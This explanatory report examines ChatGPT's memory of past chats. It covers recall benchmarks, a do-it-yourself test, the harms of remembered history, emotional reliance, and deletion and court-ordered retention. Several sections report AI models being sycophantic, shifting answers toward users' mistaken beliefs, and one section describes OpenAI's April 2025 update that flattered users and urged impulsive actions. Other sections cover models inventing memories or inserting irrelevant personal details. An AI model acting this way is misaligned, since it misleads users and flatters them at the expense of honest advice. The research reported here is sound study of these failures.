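In OpenAI's June evaluation, the same generation of memory scored 41.5% for recalling facts, well below either of these scores, probably because the questions and histories were different. Comparing percentages from two memory tests as if they were on one scale can therefore be misleading.

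Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model could do without a memory system by reading the entire chat history. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the 500 questions correctly when it received only the relevant chats, but 60.6% when it received the full 115,000 tokens. A model can therefore miss relevant details even when the whole history fits in its context window.

### Better systems and longer histories

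Specialised systems now do very well on the shorter version of LongMemEval. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) describes one that searches by words and by meanings and combines the results with rank fusion, as in the schug example. The system then gives Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a user's machine, up to 24,000 tokens of dated quotations from the old chats. With this setup, it answered 463 of the 500 questions correctly (92.6%). *LycheeMemory V2*, an August 2026 paper about another system, reports 92.2% with GPT-4.1 mini.

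In Yadav's comparisons, the same model got 464 right when given the full history, about 4.7 times as much text. That was only one more than it got with search. With passages chosen by keywords alone, it got 425. On this benchmark, then, a good search did almost as well as reading everything, while a simpler search did considerably worse.

When Yadav ran the same 500 questions with about 1.5 million tokens of history, the system got 427 right, or 85.4%. Most of the extra errors were on questions that needed information from several chats or involved time. The model received only about 1.6% of each history, so the search had far more chances to leave something out.

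These results come from Yadav, who developed the product and used the benchmark's questions while building it. The grading also adds some uncertainty. The grading model accepted 463 answers when it could check them only against a reference answer, and 475 from the same set when it could check the original chats.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark whose histories are harder to search than LongMemEval's. It has 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens and 2,000 questions that test ten abilities. Each conversation follows one simulated user through a continuous story, so the irrelevant passages resemble the relevant ones more than LongMemEval's unrelated chats do.

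Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built Memora, which simulates ten professionals chatting for a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 chats per person. Memora's 600 questions require a system to remember facts, reason from them or make recommendations, and the scoring penalises outdated information.

| Benchmark | History | Questions | System | Score out of 100 |
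|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, shorter | 115,000 tokens | 500 | MemStrata | 92.6 |
| LongMemEval, longer | 1.5 million tokens | 500 | MemStrata | 85.4 |
| BEAM in 2025 | 1 million tokens | Part of the 2,000 | Llama 4 Maverick with the researchers' own memory system | 33.6 |
| BEAM in 2026 | 1 million tokens | 300 | MemStrata | 73.8 |
| Memora, remembering | About 2,000 chats | Part of the 300 for a quarter | GPT-5.2 with no memory system | 23.4 |
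| Memora, remembering | About 2,000 chats | Part of the 300 for a quarter | A-Mem, the best of six memory systems | 40.8 |

The 23.4 isn't a score for ChatGPT, although GPT-5.2 was ChatGPT's main model when the January search launched. Uddin and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 as much of the history as fitted in its context window and no way to search the rest. The six memory systems could look things up, but all of them used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, to write the answers.

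Some of the researchers work at Genies, a technology company. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* calls the results "humbling" and mentions spot checks on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It says that recall is one of the easier things to get right and that the real difficulty is keeping up with changes in the user's life.

BEAM scores have more than doubled in a year. Better models probably account for much of the gain, but the questions and grading were not identical. *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* (Kim and Koch, 2026) checked BEAM's scoring and could not establish whether the answers were correct. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) uses a corrected judging setup for the benchmark. A difference of a few points on BEAM is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

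A newer benchmark, *LongMemEval-V2*, has much longer histories, of 25 million to 115 million tokens. But it tests what software agents learn from using websites, so its scores don't apply to personal chats.

If a small model with a good search can answer more than 90% of questions about three months of chats, OpenAI should be able to build something at least as good for ChatGPT. But none of these later studies tested ChatGPT's search, so they don't show that it has.

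### Questions that need more than one fact

ChatGPT needs only the March chat to answer "How many chillies did I settle on?", but to answer "How many hot sauces have I made this year?" it needs every chat about a sauce the user made. If there are five such chats and the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all five only 59% of the time. If it misses one, ChatGPT will give a wrong number that looks normal, because the search returns the best matches and cannot confirm that the list is complete.

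MemStrata was less accurate when a question needed information from several chats. It answered 66 of 70 questions about a fact the user gave in one chat and all 56 about a fact the assistant gave, but 117 of 133 that needed several chats. An earlier version, which gave the model at most about 7,000 tokens, did just as well on the single-chat facts but answered only 92 of the 133. The two versions differed in other ways too, but more tokens would plausibly help most when the evidence is spread across chats.

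Memora is much more demanding. A question about a quarter's chats depends on 28 earlier chats on average, whereas 85% of LongMemEval's questions depend on no more than two. The best system scored 11 out of 100 on Memora's reasoning questions about a quarter's chats. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 reasoning errors and found that all involved incomplete retrieval. In one example, a user had logged several expenses against a monthly budget. The systems said only that the user was within budget, without working out how much was left.

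For a question like this, users can ask ChatGPT to list each item with its date before giving a total, because a missing sauce is easier to notice in a list than from the total alone.

Putting events in order requires the right dates as well as the right chats. The date of a chat may not be the date of the event, because a user who writes on Tuesday that they made harissa "last weekend" made it two or three days earlier. BEAM scores these questions with a version of Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of events. If there are no ties, it is:

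tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Four events make six pairs. If an answer swaps two neighbouring events, five pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Random orders average 0. In the 2025 tests, every model and method scored between 0.16 and 0.27, partly because answers also lose marks for leaving events out.

Searching by date helps with questions about time. Wu and colleagues had a model work out the relevant period from the question and then searched only that period. With a strong model, the search found 6.8% to 11.3% more of the evidence for these questions.

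Facts that have changed are also hard to retrieve correctly, because the search may put an old version first, as with the revised training plan. In one of Memora's examples, a user who liked non-fiction switches to contemporary fiction, but the system still recommends a historical biography. Outdated information caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors that Uddin and colleagues examined.

The scoring rules matter a lot here. LongMemEval accepts an answer that includes old information, as long as the updated fact is there too. MemStrata's 94.9% on these questions is therefore a score under a lenient rule. Memora subtracts points for old information:

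score = share of current facts included − w × share of outdated facts repeated

w = number of outdated facts ÷ number of current and outdated facts

If the result is negative, the score is 0. Suppose the user cut the chillies in their schug recipe from eight to five, and later cut the garlic from four cloves to two, but kept the two bunches of coriander. There are three current facts and two outdated ones, so w is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If ChatGPT lists eight chillies, two cloves and two bunches, it includes two of the three current facts and repeats one of the two outdated ones. Its score is 0.67 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.47, compared with 0.67 without the penalty.

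The average penalty for the six memory systems was about 60% larger with three months of history than with one week. As its history grows, a system that keeps everything has more old versions of details to choose from.

The lowest scores on BEAM were for questions about contradictions, which differ from changes because neither statement replaces the other. No model or method scored above 6 out of 100 on these questions in 2025. For example, a user might write in one chat that they have never made harissa and complain in another that their harissa was too hot. If they then ask whether they have made it before, the best reply points out the conflict. If the search finds only one of the two statements, the answer will look settled.

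Some answers depend on what the assistant wrote. If ChatGPT suggests three sauces and the user replies "the second one", the reply is unclear without the list of suggestions. Kim and Koch compared keeping a user's messages with keeping an equal amount of the most recent text. Keeping the user's messages helped one model, Qwen, with requirements the user had stated directly, but it did worse when the answer depended on something the assistant had offered earlier. A memory that stores only the user's side, as ChatGPT's list of recent chats did in 2025, has this weakness.

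### Admitting that something never came up

When a user asks about something they never discussed, the system should say it has no record of it. Only 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions test this, so a system that invented answers to all 30 could still score 94% overall.

The amount of text a model reads can affect this ability and ordinary recall in opposite ways. The table gives Llama 4 Maverick's 2025 BEAM scores on million-token conversations. In one test the model had the conversation in its context window, and in the other it had only the five exchanges that best matched the question.

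| Ability, scored out of 100 | Conversation in the window | Five retrieved exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting there is no answer | 22.1 | 74.2 |
| Finding a fact | 48.9 | 43.1 |
| Using an updated fact | 16.4 | 34.2 |
| Combining several passages | 17.4 | 24.5 |
| Resolving a contradiction | 4.6 | 2.8 |

In a million tokens, the model could nearly always find something that resembled an answer. When it read only five exchanges, it was much more likely to report that there was no answer, and only slightly worse at finding facts. Kim and Koch saw a milder version of this on 1,100 BEAM questions. As they gave the model more passages, its scores on answerable questions generally rose by smaller and smaller amounts, while its scores on unanswerable ones sometimes fell.

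A high score for admitting ignorance proves little by itself, because a program that answered every question with "I can't find that" would get full marks. A useful test also has to include questions whose answers do appear in past conversations.

### When the user doesn't ask directly

These benchmarks mostly use direct questions, but people often refer to an old chat without asking about it. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied this in *MemUse* with 40 people who chatted for four months with Luke, an AI diary companion running on GPT-4.1 mini. Across 1,872 sessions, they found 72 moments when a user tested Luke's memory or mentioned something from an earlier session.

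In one case, a user planned to relax with "the music Luke recommended". Luke had suggested Bruno Mars and several Japanese musicians in earlier sessions. The model had the full history in its context window, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and didn't name any of the artists. When the researchers asked it directly about the recommended artists, it listed them correctly.

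Over all 72 moments, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about the earlier sessions correctly, but its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. The second figure overstates the problem, because a friendly reply doesn't need to name five musicians. The replies showed some memory of the subject in 22.2% of cases, which is a fairer measure.

Sumida and colleagues found a similar gap with stronger models. Users also gave higher ratings to sessions in which Luke picked up on what they had mentioned, though this result is based on only 48 sessions. Giving Luke more memory did not change average ratings, perhaps because it so rarely did this.

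ChatGPT can miss a hint for the same reasons Luke did, and also because it may not search past conversations at all. A success rate measured with direct questions is therefore probably close to the best a user can expect, and ChatGPT will do worse when the user only alludes to the past.

### A test with 50 planted facts

Plus and Pro users can use their own accounts to measure how often ChatGPT finds past details. They need 50 made-up facts that nobody could guess, such as the name of an imaginary paint colour for the hall, so that a correct reply shows ChatGPT found the fact rather than guessed it. They mention each fact once, in a separate chat about something else, without asking ChatGPT to remember it. They should keep the list of answers outside ChatGPT.

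The chats then need to get old. A month is probably enough to push them off the list of recent chats for someone who uses ChatGPT daily, but waiting a few months would test long-term recall better. People who don't want to wait can take 50 details from real old chats instead. Picking those chats at random avoids favoring the ones they remember best, which may also be the easiest to find.

Each question goes in a new chat and refers clearly to the past, as in "What paint did I choose for the hall when we talked about it before?" Each fact should get only one question, because the test chat becomes part of the history and ChatGPT could find the answer there on a second attempt instead of in the original conversation.

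If ChatGPT finds 41 of the 50, its success rate is 82%. Another 50 facts would give a somewhat different result, and a 95% interval gives a range for the underlying rate. The Wilson formula works well for small tests like this:

interval = (p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the success rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.82 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 69% to 90%. With 164 correct answers out of 200, also 82%, it would narrow to between 76% and 87%. For TechRadar's single successful trial, it runs from 21% to 100%.

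The width matters when comparing two results. If the user repeats the test with new facts after an update and the score falls from 41 to 36, chance could easily explain the difference. Even identical questions can produce slightly different scores. When Yadav sent the same requests to the same model again, about 2% of the grades changed, or one in 50.

The result measures ChatGPT's memory as a whole rather than search alone, because some of the facts may have been in the preloaded profile. Checking the memory summary isn't a reliable way to tell whether they were, because the summary can leave out details. A link to the original chat under the reply is better evidence that the search found the fact.

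How ChatGPT fails is also worth recording. If it says in all nine failures that it can't find the fact, the user loses some time, but if it gives wrong paint colours instead, the user may buy the wrong paint.

The user can measure how often ChatGPT invents memories by mixing in 25 questions about things they never mentioned, such as the paint colour they chose for a bathroom. These should sound as natural as the other questions. If ChatGPT invents an answer to 2 of the 25, the measured rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Even if it invents nothing, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

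## When remembered history makes answers worse

Soon after ChatGPT began using past chats in April 2025, Willison uploaded a photo of a dog called Cleo and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The costume was good, but ChatGPT had added a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where Willison lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. Willison told it to "ditch the sign", and the next image stayed much closer to the original photo.

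ChatGPT had the right town, but nothing in the request called for it. The same remembered fact also spoiled Willison's photo-location experiment.

Remembered history can lead ChatGPT to add irrelevant details, present an old fact as current, or shift its answer towards what the user already believes. Researchers call the last problem sycophancy. It is the hardest of the three to notice because people rarely question an answer that agrees with them.

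### Details that don't belong

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of about ten memories followed by a question. In 200 of the tests, the list included memories from another part of the user's life that were irrelevant to the question. These memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of those tests. The rate was 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 91% for one version of the open model Qwen3.

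Failures should be much rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a test as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. But the memories clearly caused failures, because randomly swapping them between tests cut the failure rates by a factor of 2 to 12. One common mistake was attributing the user's traits to somebody else. For example, a model might suggest schug, a hot sauce, for a friend because it suits the user.

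The type of memory system also affects how much worse the answers get. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,700 questions, with no memory and with four memory systems. It scored the answers for irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy, and memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o mini scored 77.6 out of 100 for leaving personal details out of answers to questions unrelated to the user's history. With MemU, a more elaborate memory system, it scored 38.0.

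Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each token it reads. On average, the models gave memory tokens more than twice as much weight as the tokens in the question. This may be why the name of a town mentioned in passing can end up on a sign.

### Facts that have expired

For Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, a journalist asked ChatGPT for a picture based on what it remembered about them. The picture showed someone wearing a wedding ring, but the journalist was no longer married. Axios didn't establish that ChatGPT had stored anything about the marriage, and an image model could have added the ring by chance. Still, an outdated fact about a marriage can be more hurtful than an outdated restaurant suggestion.

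Outdated preferences are harder to notice than outdated plans, because changes in taste have no set date. In *To grow, we must forget… but now AI remembers everything*, Chivavibul imagines a friend who always books the same Italian restaurant because you once said you didn't like sushi. The essay has no data on how often assistants make this mistake, but Uddin and colleagues found that outdated information caused most of the recommendation errors they examined.

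### Agreeing with the user

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but reports no evidence that it did so broadly. Researchers have since found that memory has a large effect on sycophancy in some models and none in others.

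Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in all ten cases that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was in the wrong.

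Each model answered with no history, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from them. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies with no history, then the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Model | No history | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
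| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Condensing the chats may explain only part of the difference, because the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Some of the conversations' effect had nothing to do with the students, since unrelated, machine-written chats also raised sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

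In a separate test with two of the models, students rated on a four-point scale how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the models the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views.

Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots because companies don't make them available to outside software. The researchers instead created profiles with a simple prompt, and ChatGPT's dreaming may do better or worse.

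### How a memory loses the correction

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, investigated why condensed memories do more harm. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception, then asked a model a question that the misconception would lead it to get wrong. Their main measure covers only questions that the model answers correctly with no history:

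sycophancy rate = correct answers that change to the user's wrong answer ÷ all answers that were correct without history

GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on moral questions was 5.7% with the full conversation in its context window and 41.2% with short notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. The rates on science and medicine were much lower, at 1.1% and 3.5%.

Mem0's notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's objection. On the moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the simulated assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. For example, if a user writes that schug keeps for three months in the fridge and ChatGPT objects, a note such as "Keeps schug for three months" leaves out the objection, which is still in the full chat.

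The researchers also varied the notes and the accompanying instructions separately. Both increased sycophancy, but the notes increased it more, so the instruction to personalise probably explains only part of the difference Jain and colleagues found.

Remembered history can make answers worse even when the model has the full transcript. In Xiang, Chen and colleagues' *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 49% of factual questions correctly with no memory, but only 31% with the whole dialogue in its context window. In one example, a user wrote that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. When the user later asks whether it is, the model may treat the old remark as evidence.

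Stronger models can still be sycophantic. GPT-5.2 almost never let irrelevant details into its answers, but it failed 59% of the time on the PersistBench questions about users' beliefs. The median failure rate on those questions for all 18 models was about 98%. The researchers had also chosen these questions to provoke failures, but the gap between GPT-5.2's two results suggests that a model can learn to ignore irrelevant details more easily than a relevant opinion.

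### Emotional reliance

Two large randomised trials found little sign that an assistant's memory makes people more attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some participants' chatbots had access to their earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health.

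Memory slightly changed how participants saw AI. On 100-point scales, it moved their view of the chatbot 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" and strengthened their impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points. Giving the chatbot a warm, relationship-seeking manner had much larger effects, of 14.5 and 11 points respectively, so personality seems to matter more than memory.

For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Participants whose chatbot had memory felt no closer to it than those whose chatbot had none. In a final task, they accepted about 0.5 more of its plausible suggestions on average, but no more of its impossible ones. The amount of personal information they shared also rose slightly faster over the five days.

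These last two results are tentative, because Akbulut and colleagues hadn't planned the analyses and didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. Accepting a plausible suggestion may also be sensible. Participants with memory were less likely than the others to agree that people should feel free to seek advice or care from chatbots.

Neither trial can rule out effects that take years to develop, and neither studied teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns that shared history can deepen emotional bonds and advises designers not to use it to create dependency.

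### When the history helps

ChatGPT can't answer some questions well without the user's history. In OpenAI's underwater photography example, ChatGPT without memory gives a long shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it recommends a particular flash trigger for the user's Sony camera and Nauticam housing. It also warns that probably no single trigger can automatically control the brightness of both of the user's flash models.

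Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI, told Axios that a nurse had suggested four vaccinations for her before a trip. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

Both examples come from OpenAI, so they show what memory can do rather than how often it helps. But they are convincing evidence that memory helps when the answer depends on facts about the user. Where a dog's owner lives is irrelevant to the dog's pelican costume, but the right flash trigger depends on the user's camera, and the right vaccinations depend on the patient's medical history.

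Accurate memories can also correct a model's mistakes. When the simulated user in Bensal and colleagues' tests held the right view, memory systems corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and about 40% on science and medicine. A model that ignored all memories would lose this benefit. GPT-5.2's restraint had a similar drawback in PersistBench, where it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of tests, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

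### What carries over to search

In most of these studies, the context window included memories whether or not the question needed them, so the findings apply most directly to preloaded memory. A past-chat search should bring in fewer irrelevant details, because it runs only when a question seems to call for one. For example, a question about a dog costume would not normally prompt a search for the user's home town.

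Even when a search runs, it can return the wrong material. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved entries even for completely unrelated questions. To test whether stricter selection would help, Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. The table shows average failure rates for minimum cosine similarities from 0 to 0.6.

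| Failure | Minimum of 0 | Minimum of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details in the answer | 50% | 0% |
| Sycophancy | 88% | 14% |
| Not making full use of helpful memories | 20% | 97% |

The strict setting was almost the same as having no memory. Using a second model to choose the memories was a better compromise. It reduced failures from irrelevant details to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, which makes sense because a user's opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about it, so a good search will find it.

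How far the sycophancy findings apply to ChatGPT's search depends on what the search returns. A long excerpt from the old chat would include both the user's claim and ChatGPT's objection. If the tool returns summaries, as Khemani reports, they could omit the objection, as Mem0's notes did. The preloaded profile also stays in the context window during a search, so its effects remain.

Outdated facts may be a bigger problem for search than for preloaded memory, because dreaming can revise an old memory entry, but an old chat stays unchanged.

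The two kinds of memory will also differ less if ChatGPT searches past conversations more often without being asked, as OpenAI's tea example suggests it might. A user who asks for an unbiased opinion on a family argument may then get an answer based on months of their own complaints.

### Keeping memories in their place

Willison wanted memory that stayed inside a project, so that woodworking lessons from an imaginary pangolin wouldn't affect chats about anything else. OpenAI released this as project-only memory in August 2025. It suits role play, experiments and work for separate clients, but it blocks useful details along with unwanted ones. It also doesn't prevent sycophancy within a project, since a project about a family argument may contain only one person's side.

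A milder approach is to sort the memories without hiding any. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best version reduced leakage of irrelevant details by 8.8% on average.

Marking a source as not relevant in ChatGPT's sources panel helps only if the panel lists the source and the user has already noticed a problem. It would be a reasonable response to an unwanted town sign, but it is less useful against sycophancy, because the user may not notice the sycophancy and the old chat may be relevant. For advice on a dispute, asking again in an unpersonalised Temporary Chat is a better check. If ChatGPT sides with the user only when it has their history, that is a reason to doubt the answer.

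Instructions to the model can help too. The best prompt in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests was an instruction to judge each memory's relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as facts. It reduced both kinds of harm and preserved more of the benefit than an instruction to ignore memories. ChatGPT users could put something similar in their custom instructions, though the researchers didn't test that.

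Other remedies are up to developers. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy without worsening factual recall, either by including the assistant's replies when extracting memories or by summarising the history. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, had the model reason about which preferences the user would want it to apply. This fixed 80% of the bad cases they observed in a large commercial assistant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses people's preferences between replies to train a model that judges whether and how a memory should affect an answer.

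For preferences that change, Chivavibul suggests letting users set memories to expire after a period such as 30 days, and having the assistant occasionally ask whether to keep, revise or forget an old one. Asking could reveal the user's change of mind about sushi, which ChatGPT can't detect unless the user mentions it.

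## Deletion, privacy and user controls

Better search of old chats can also bring back things the user would prefer to forget. ChatGPT might mention a remark from three years ago, perhaps while somebody else is looking at the screen. OpenAI offers several ways to delete or hide such a remark, but most affect only one copy of it.

### Following one diagnosis

Suppose a Plus subscriber tells ChatGPT in March that they have epilepsy, uploads a letter from their neurologist, and asks ChatGPT to remember the diagnosis when it suggests activities. In June, while helping them plan a trip, ChatGPT reads an email from the clinic through their connected Gmail account. In July they archive the March chat to tidy the sidebar. In December they want ChatGPT to forget the whole subject.

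According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. This training isn't guaranteed to work, and OpenAI warns on its memory help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

| Where the diagnosis may be | How to remove it | What that leaves |
|---|---|---|
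| The original chat | Delete the chat | A saved memory made from it, a separately saved file, and any other chat that mentions epilepsy |
| The same chat after archiving | Delete it from the list of archived chats | The same |
| A saved memory | Delete the memory | Every mention of epilepsy in past chats |
| The memory summary | Delete the item, or delete the summary and turn memory off | The chats and files it came from |
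| The neurologist's letter | Delete the file from Library or Space, where ChatGPT keeps saved files | The chat that discussed the letter |
| Gmail | Disconnect the account | The email itself, and any chat that already used it |

Archiving a chat removes it from the sidebar but doesn't shorten the time OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact to check their archived chats as well as their regular ones.

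Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading more email, but the June chat still contains whatever ChatGPT took from the clinic's message. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that the user has to delete the conversation to remove it. If the user had also added the neurologist's letter to a project, that copy would last until they deleted the file or the project.

It makes sense to delete the chats and files before the memories. If the user deletes only the saved memory, a past-chat search could still find the March conversation, and dreaming might use it to put the diagnosis back into the profile. OpenAI similarly warns that after a user turns memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from any remaining chats.

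The user can check the result by asking "What do you know about my epilepsy?" in a temporary chat with personalisation on, which can use existing memories but can't create any. Asking in a regular chat would add another record of the diagnosis. The user can also request an export of their data and search it for "epilepsy" and the name of the clinic, which should reveal chats they had forgotten.

### How long deletion takes

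According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT immediately removes a deleted chat from the user's account, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's support staff can't restore it.

OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer to meet security or legal obligations. It also doesn't promise to delete a copy that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. De-identifying a chat means removing or masking names and other details that point to a person. This is difficult because a rare illness and the name of a small town may together be enough to identify someone.

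When a user turns off Reference chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. When a user deletes a saved memory, ChatGPT stops using it for personalisation, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

If the subscriber removed every copy on 1 December, all of these periods would end by 31 December, unless an exception applied. OpenAI says that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate, but doesn't specify how long, so ChatGPT might still mention epilepsy shortly after 1 December.

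The memory summary's "Delete and turn off memory" option may not delete everything ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI says it deletes the remembered information "shown in the summary", but the summary is incomplete, and OpenAI's wording does not make clear what happens to the rest. OpenAI's promise for the Reference chat history switch is broader. It covers information remembered from past chats whether or not the user can see it, but not every account has the switch.

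### When a court stopped the deletions

For about four and a half months in 2025, a legal obligation overrode the 30-day rule for most ChatGPT users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations had brought similar claims. The plaintiffs suspected that users who had obtained newspaper articles through ChatGPT might be especially likely to delete the evidence.

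On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang noted that OpenAI had given no sign that it would preserve this data without an order, and that the number of deleted conversations appeared to be significant.

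The order affected Free, Plus, Pro and Team users but not Enterprise or Edu customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. It stored the chats separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. The order's wording seems to cover temporary chats too, since OpenAI would normally have deleted those.

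OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations that the court approved on 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI would continue to preserve the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would keep preserving output from certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* likewise reported that OpenAI still had to preserve some logs.

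OpenAI describes the remaining material as limited user data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because, under the 30-day rule, a chat that a user deleted in mid-April could still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived in May. OpenAI was still storing data from this period in October 2025 and has not announced that it has deleted the data. If an American deleted a chat about their epilepsy in June 2025, OpenAI may therefore still have it.

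The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, The Times originally demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work, but Wang rejected this.

In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's decision. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy. OpenAI complied after running the chats through a process intended to remove or mask personal information. It also restricted access to stop The Times from copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant to the case.

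In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and news articles.

The news organisations have since accused OpenAI of deleting too much. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company for allegedly hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that the alleged misconduct included deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. These are one side's claims. In November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide a case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government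 included, against New York Times*).

Choosing another assistant might not have avoided this problem. OpenAI says Wang and The Times both cited Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate case.

### The main controls compared

Users who don't want to delete anything can limit what ChatGPT does with it instead. These controls have similar purposes but quite different effects.

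| Control | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalise replies | Past chats, which ChatGPT can draw on again if the user turns memory back on |
| Reference chat history off | ChatGPT stops using past chats, and OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion | Saved memories and the original chats |
| Temporary chat | The conversation stays out of the history and creates no memories | Existing memories; OpenAI may also keep a copy of the conversation for up to 30 days |
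| Locked chat | ChatGPT hides the conversation, and new messages in it don't affect regular chats | Anything ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat |
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The chat, file or email that contains it |

Turning off Reference chat history to hide one diagnosis also disables the January 2026 search for everything else. "Don't mention this again" may be enough for someone who is tired of hearing about an old hobby, but OpenAI promises only to reduce future references. The information is still there, so deleting the copies is safer for a sensitive fact.

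### Temporary chats

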